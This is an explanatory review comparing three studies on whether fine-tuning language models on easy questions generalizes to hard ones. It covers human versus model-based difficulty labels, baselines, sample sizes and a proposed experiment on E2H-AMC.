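Hase and colleagues recommend testing on questions that are private or newer than the model's training data. Contests are a good source because they publish new problems at known tiers every year. Their main drawback is that they have few problems. A year's AIME has 30, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

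## The same experiments with a score for each question

Questions with the same grade or level vary widely in difficulty, so the easy and hard groups in experiments with ready-made labels probably overlap a great deal. To reduce the overlap, Ding and colleagues and Kordi and colleagues gave each question a difficulty score and sorted the questions into narrow bands. Both teams found that training on one band helps most with questions of similar difficulty. This seems to contradict Hase and colleagues, who found that easy questions are nearly as useful for training as hard ones, but the studies differ in much more than how they label difficulty.

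Two problems from level 5 of MATH show how much a single level can hide. One is to solve

(66 − 2ˣ) / (2ˣ + 3) = (4 − 2ˣ) / (2ˣ⁺¹ + 6)

In the equation, the denominator on the right is twice the one on the left, so 2(66 − 2ˣ) = 4 − 2ˣ, which gives 2ˣ = 128 and x = 7. The other problem asks for the average number of cards between the two jokers in a shuffled deck. Each of the other 52 cards is equally likely to be above both jokers, between them or below them, so the answer is 52/3. Kordi and colleagues used language models' results to put the equation in the sixth of ten difficulty bands and the card problem in the ninth.

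### Seven bands and a random sample

Ding and colleagues used E2H-AMC, GSM8K and chess puzzles from Lichess. The difficulty scores for E2H-AMC's contest problems and the chess puzzles are based on people's results, and those for GSM8K on the results of thousands of language models. They divided the training questions in each dataset into seven bands and fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on each band. For the two mathematics datasets, they used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. For E2H-AMC, they had 2,975 training problems, or about 425 per band, and 1,000 test problems.

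They also trained one copy on a random sample of the same size, which contained questions of every difficulty, and used it as the baseline:

gain = accuracy after training on one band − accuracy after training on the random sample

The gains were highest where the training and test questions were about equally difficult. In both mathematics datasets, copies trained on the harder bands did much worse than the copy trained on the random sample.

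A negative gain in this study doesn't mean that the training was useless. About a seventh of the random sample comes from the same difficulty band as the test questions, so an easy band has to compete with a training set that includes hard questions. Suppose a model solves 30% of the hardest questions zero-shot, 37% after training on the easiest band, 40% after training on a random sample, and 41% after training on the hardest band. The value of the easy training then depends on the baseline:

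| Baseline | Result of the easy training |
|---|---|
| Random sample, as in Ding and colleagues | 3 points worse |
| Zero-shot score, as in Kordi and colleagues | 7 points better |
| Zero-shot score and hard training, as in Hase and colleagues | SGR of 7/11, or 64% |

The random baseline also guarantees that some bands will look bad, even if every band helped a lot. If training on a random sample works about as well as the seven bands do on average, the seven gains at any test difficulty must add up to roughly zero. The experiment can still show which bands help more than others, and it gives reasonable evidence that the bands closest to the test difficulty help most. But the SGR also requires a zero-shot score, so these gains alone aren't enough to tell how much of the benefit of training on hard questions can be had by training on an easy band.

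The baseline is a single training run for each dataset, so random variation in that run shifts the results for all seven bands. Ding and colleagues also interpolated between the bands to draw a continuous map of the gains, which makes the pattern look more precise than seven runs can justify.

For chess, Ding and colleagues used versions of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, retrained on chess games with a vocabulary of chess moves. The gains extended further from the training difficulty than they did in mathematics. They suspect that ordinary fine-tuning generalizes poorly when large models learn from complex problems like those in contests. But the model, vocabulary and subject all differed between the two experiments, so it is hard to tell which mattered.

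### Ten bands and the zero-shot score

Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned seven instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models (models already trained to follow instructions and answer questions) with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The six datasets were ARC, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro, MATH, BBH (a collection of varied reasoning tasks) and MuSR (questions about long stories, such as murder mysteries). The researchers split each dataset into ten equal bands by the Rasch model's difficulty scores. They trained a copy of each model on one band at a time, making five passes through the band and updating all the weights. They tested it on the other nine bands and compared the results with the model's zero-shot scores.

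The gains were largest in neighbouring bands and shrank as the difficulty gap grew. At wide gaps, accuracy eventually fell below the zero-shot score, both when the test questions were harder than the training questions and when they were easier. The datasets differed a good deal:

- **MMLU-Pro:** Models trained on the easiest band did well on nearby easy bands, but their results quickly got worse from the sixth band upward.
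- **BBH:** Training on the hardest bands made models worse at easy questions.
- **GSM8K:** Training on one band helped moderately on others in the Qwen models, but for most bands it didn't help the Llama models.
- **ARC:** Training made almost no difference, whichever bands the researchers used.

Apart from such exceptions, the general pattern was similar in models of different sizes.

Some of these results are based on few questions. The leaderboard data cover only test sets, so Kordi and colleagues had to take both training and test questions from them. A band has about 1,203 questions in MMLU-Pro and 525 in BBH, but only 132 each in GSM8K and MATH, 117 in ARC and 76 in MuSR. If fine-tuning changes whether a model is right on a fifth of the questions, with no real improvement or decline, chance alone could move its score by about 8 points in a GSM8K band and 2.5 points in an MMLU-Pro band.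 MMLU-Pro therefore provides the most reliable evidence about any particular pair of bands.

In the MATH experiment, even the easiest band consists of level 5 problems. Fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions or final answers lowered every model's score significantly, so the researchers had Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B attempt each problem many times and replaced the original solutions with correct ones from these attempts. If a model never solved a problem, the original solution presumably stayed in the training data. Such problems would mostly be in the hardest bands, so poor results from training on these bands may partly reflect the style of the original solutions. The researchers also limited answers to 256 tokens, which is short for a level 5 problem, so some failures may be unfinished answers.

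A score below zero-shot can have causes other than difficulty. Adjusting all the weights of an instruction-tuned model on a small set of questions may damage abilities it already had. Such damage could lower scores everywhere, but it doesn't easily explain why they fell further as the gap grew.

A difference in subject matter could explain that, because BBH's bands probably contain different tasks in different proportions. For example, one question in the easiest band asks for the value of "(not True) and True and False". A model trained on that band may fail on the hardest one partly because it has practised a different kind of task.

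### How the studies differ

| | Hase and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty label | Mostly human measures, such as school grade and course level | A score per question, from people's results (contests, chess) or models' results (GSM8K) | A score per question, from thousands of models' results |
| Groups per dataset | 2 or 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Baseline | Zero-shot score and training on hard questions | Training on a random sample | Zero-shot score |
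| Training | Prompts with ten examples; linear probes and QLoRA, generally on up to 160 questions | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning of all weights on 76 to 1,203 questions |
| Models | Pretrained models, mainly Llama 2 with up to 70 billion parameters | GPT-3.5 Turbo; GPT-2 for chess | Instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters |
| Test questions | Mainly the hard group | All difficulties | The nine bands not used for training |

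Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated generalization between difficulty levels, and give three possible reasons. First, human labels don't match difficulty for models, so the easy and hard groups overlap. Second, two or three groups are too few to test wide gaps in difficulty. Third, their own six datasets cover a broader range of skills, so their results depend less on any one dataset.

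The first two reasons are plausible, and a rough calculation shows how they combine. Suppose the questions' difficulty for models follows a bell curve. The table gives the gap in average difficulty between the training and test groups, in standard deviations:

| Training and test groups | Gap |
|---|---|
| Two halves, split by a label with a correlation of 0.2 with difficulty | 0.4 |
| Two halves, split by an exact difficulty score | 1.6 |
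| Neighbouring tenths | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Easiest and hardest tenths | 3.5 |

Replacing the weak label with an exact score makes the gap between the easy and hard groups four times as wide, and using only the easiest and hardest tenths of the questions more than doubles it again. The easy and hard groups in a study that uses school grades may differ in difficulty for models about as little as neighbouring bands in the study by Kordi and colleagues, who found that generalization was best between such bands. The findings of both studies could therefore be correct for the gaps tested.

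Much of the remaining disagreement can be explained without the difficulty label. On ARC, Hase and colleagues found an SGR of 96% between grades 3 to 5 and grade 8, while Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain from training on any band. But if even training on a neighbouring band adds almost nothing, there is almost no gain for easy training to recover, and the SGR is close to 0/0. Instruction-tuned models may already have learned what Hase and colleagues' ten examples brought out in a pretrained model. The ARC results therefore don't show that easy questions are worse than hard ones for training.

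Kordi and colleagues also left out the results for training and testing on the same band, because the questions would have been identical. That was sensible, but it leaves no direct equivalent of Hase and colleagues' hard training. The closest substitute is training on a neighbouring band. If training on the ninth band raises a model's score on the tenth and training on the first band lowers it, the SGR for the first band is negative.

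On GSM8K, the same difficulty scores and training method gave moderate generalization in Qwen models and almost none in Llama models, so the model family must matter too.

The training method may also matter. Five passes of full fine-tuning can do lasting damage to a model, unlike ten examples in a prompt. Kordi and colleagues cite *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025), which also based difficulty on language models but trained with GRPO. It found that the hardest examples gave the largest improvements and easy ones added little. Studies using model-based difficulty have thus reached different conclusions about which questions to train on.

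Ding and colleagues found that gains clustered around the training difficulty both on E2H-AMC, whose scores come from students, and on GSM8K, whose scores come from models. This suggests that a finer scale can reveal the pattern whether people or models provide the results. The E2H-AMC result isn't a clean test, because the scores depend heavily on the contest. A model trained on AMC problems may do better on other AMC problems because they are similar in style.

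### Whether people can label the questions

The broader objection to scores based on models' failures is that they don't identify the questions that people can answer reliably, which is what the label is supposed to do in research on scalable oversight. Kordi and colleagues conclude that human measures of difficulty "are not well-suited for studying LLMs". They are probably right, at least about school grades, when the goal is to predict how a model responds to training.

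A researcher who kept only questions that are easy for models would throw out the third-grade question about the rolling ball, which a primary school teacher could label, and keep the one about magnetron sputtering, which may require a specialist. The results of training on such a set therefore wouldn't show whether people can supervise a model using only questions they understand.

Questions that people can label probably include some that are hard for models and some that are easy. Kordi and colleagues recommend training data with a range of difficulties, and questions chosen by school grade may have that range by accident. Their results are therefore less discouraging for human supervision than the failure of the narrow bands suggests.

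This only helps if the questions people can label are about as hard for models as those they can't label. That may be roughly true of exam questions, but an unsolved research problem is probably hard for both people and models. All the questions people could label might then be much easier for the model than the task it has to do, and the poor results at wide gaps would be a serious concern.

People and models may also agree more about difficulty than school grades suggest. Ding and colleagues asked 50 participants which of two questions was harder, with five people judging each pair. The majority agreed with the scores from language models on 94% of the GSM8K pairs and 74% of the ARC pairs. By comparison, a measure with a rank correlation of 0.2 would agree on about 56% of randomly chosen pairs. Grade may therefore correlate weakly with difficulty for models partly because it is a poor measure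 of difficulty for people too.

The check used only 100 pairs per dataset, and many participants said the ARC questions were hard to rank. Agreement would also be higher if the questions in each pair were far apart in difficulty. And people's opinions about which question is harder may differ from how well they do on those questions.

Model-based scores have their own weakness in the hardest band. If a question's answer key is wrong, strong models will be marked wrong and the question will look extremely difficult. Kordi and colleagues chose the Rasch model partly because it puts questions that no model answered correctly at the hard end of the scale, whereas a more complex version put them near the middle. Some of these questions are presumably just hard, but any with faulty keys would teach a model errors during training and hide real improvement in the test.

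Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that the scores will also change as models improve. A question's school grade stays the same, which makes it easier to compare studies from different years.

### How to isolate the label

To find out how much the label matters, researchers would have to change it and keep everything else the same. Hase and colleagues came fairly close. They also reported easy-to-hard generalization with a model-based measure of difficulty, which is evidence that switching to such a measure doesn't by itself reverse their conclusion. But the measure came from only a few models, and because the researchers used it for a coarse split, the experiment didn't test the wide gaps between the extreme bands.

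A fuller version could use E2H-AMC, because its problems have contest tiers and scores based on people's results. Researchers could calculate model-based scores by running many models on the same problems. The experiment would then have four steps:

1. Set aside a random group of test problems.
2. Split the remaining problems into easy and hard halves three times: by contest tier, by people's scores and by models' scores.
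3. For each split, train copies of the same model on equal numbers of easy, hard and randomly chosen problems. Repeat this with several random draws.
4. Test every copy, and the original model zero-shot, on the test problems that are hard by each of the three measures.

A high SGR for contest tiers but a low one for both kinds of score would mean that the tiers were too coarse to show a real failure to generalize. A low SGR for models' scores alone would mean that the important difference was between people and models. Similar SGRs for all three would suggest that the earlier studies got different results because of their models, training methods or baselines.

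Step 4 is important because changing the label normally changes the test questions too. With only one test set per split, researchers couldn't tell whether a lower SGR came from worse training data or a harder test.

The experiment would also need to control for the gap in average difficulty between the easy and hard halves. An exact score separates the halves much more than a weak label does, and that alone could lower the SGR. Researchers could use the models' scores to choose easy and hard training sets with the same gap as the sets chosen by contest tier. If the SGR then rose to the level for contest tiers, the wider gap would be the likely explanation for the lower SGR.

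E2H-AMC is large enough for a reasonably precise test. Suppose training on hard problems beats training on easy ones by 3 percentage points, and exactly one of the two trained models is right on 15% of the test problems. Researchers would need about 1,300 hard test problems to detect the difference reliably. If they set aside 2,600 of the 3,975 problems for testing, about half of those would be hard by each measure, and 1,375 problems would remain for training.
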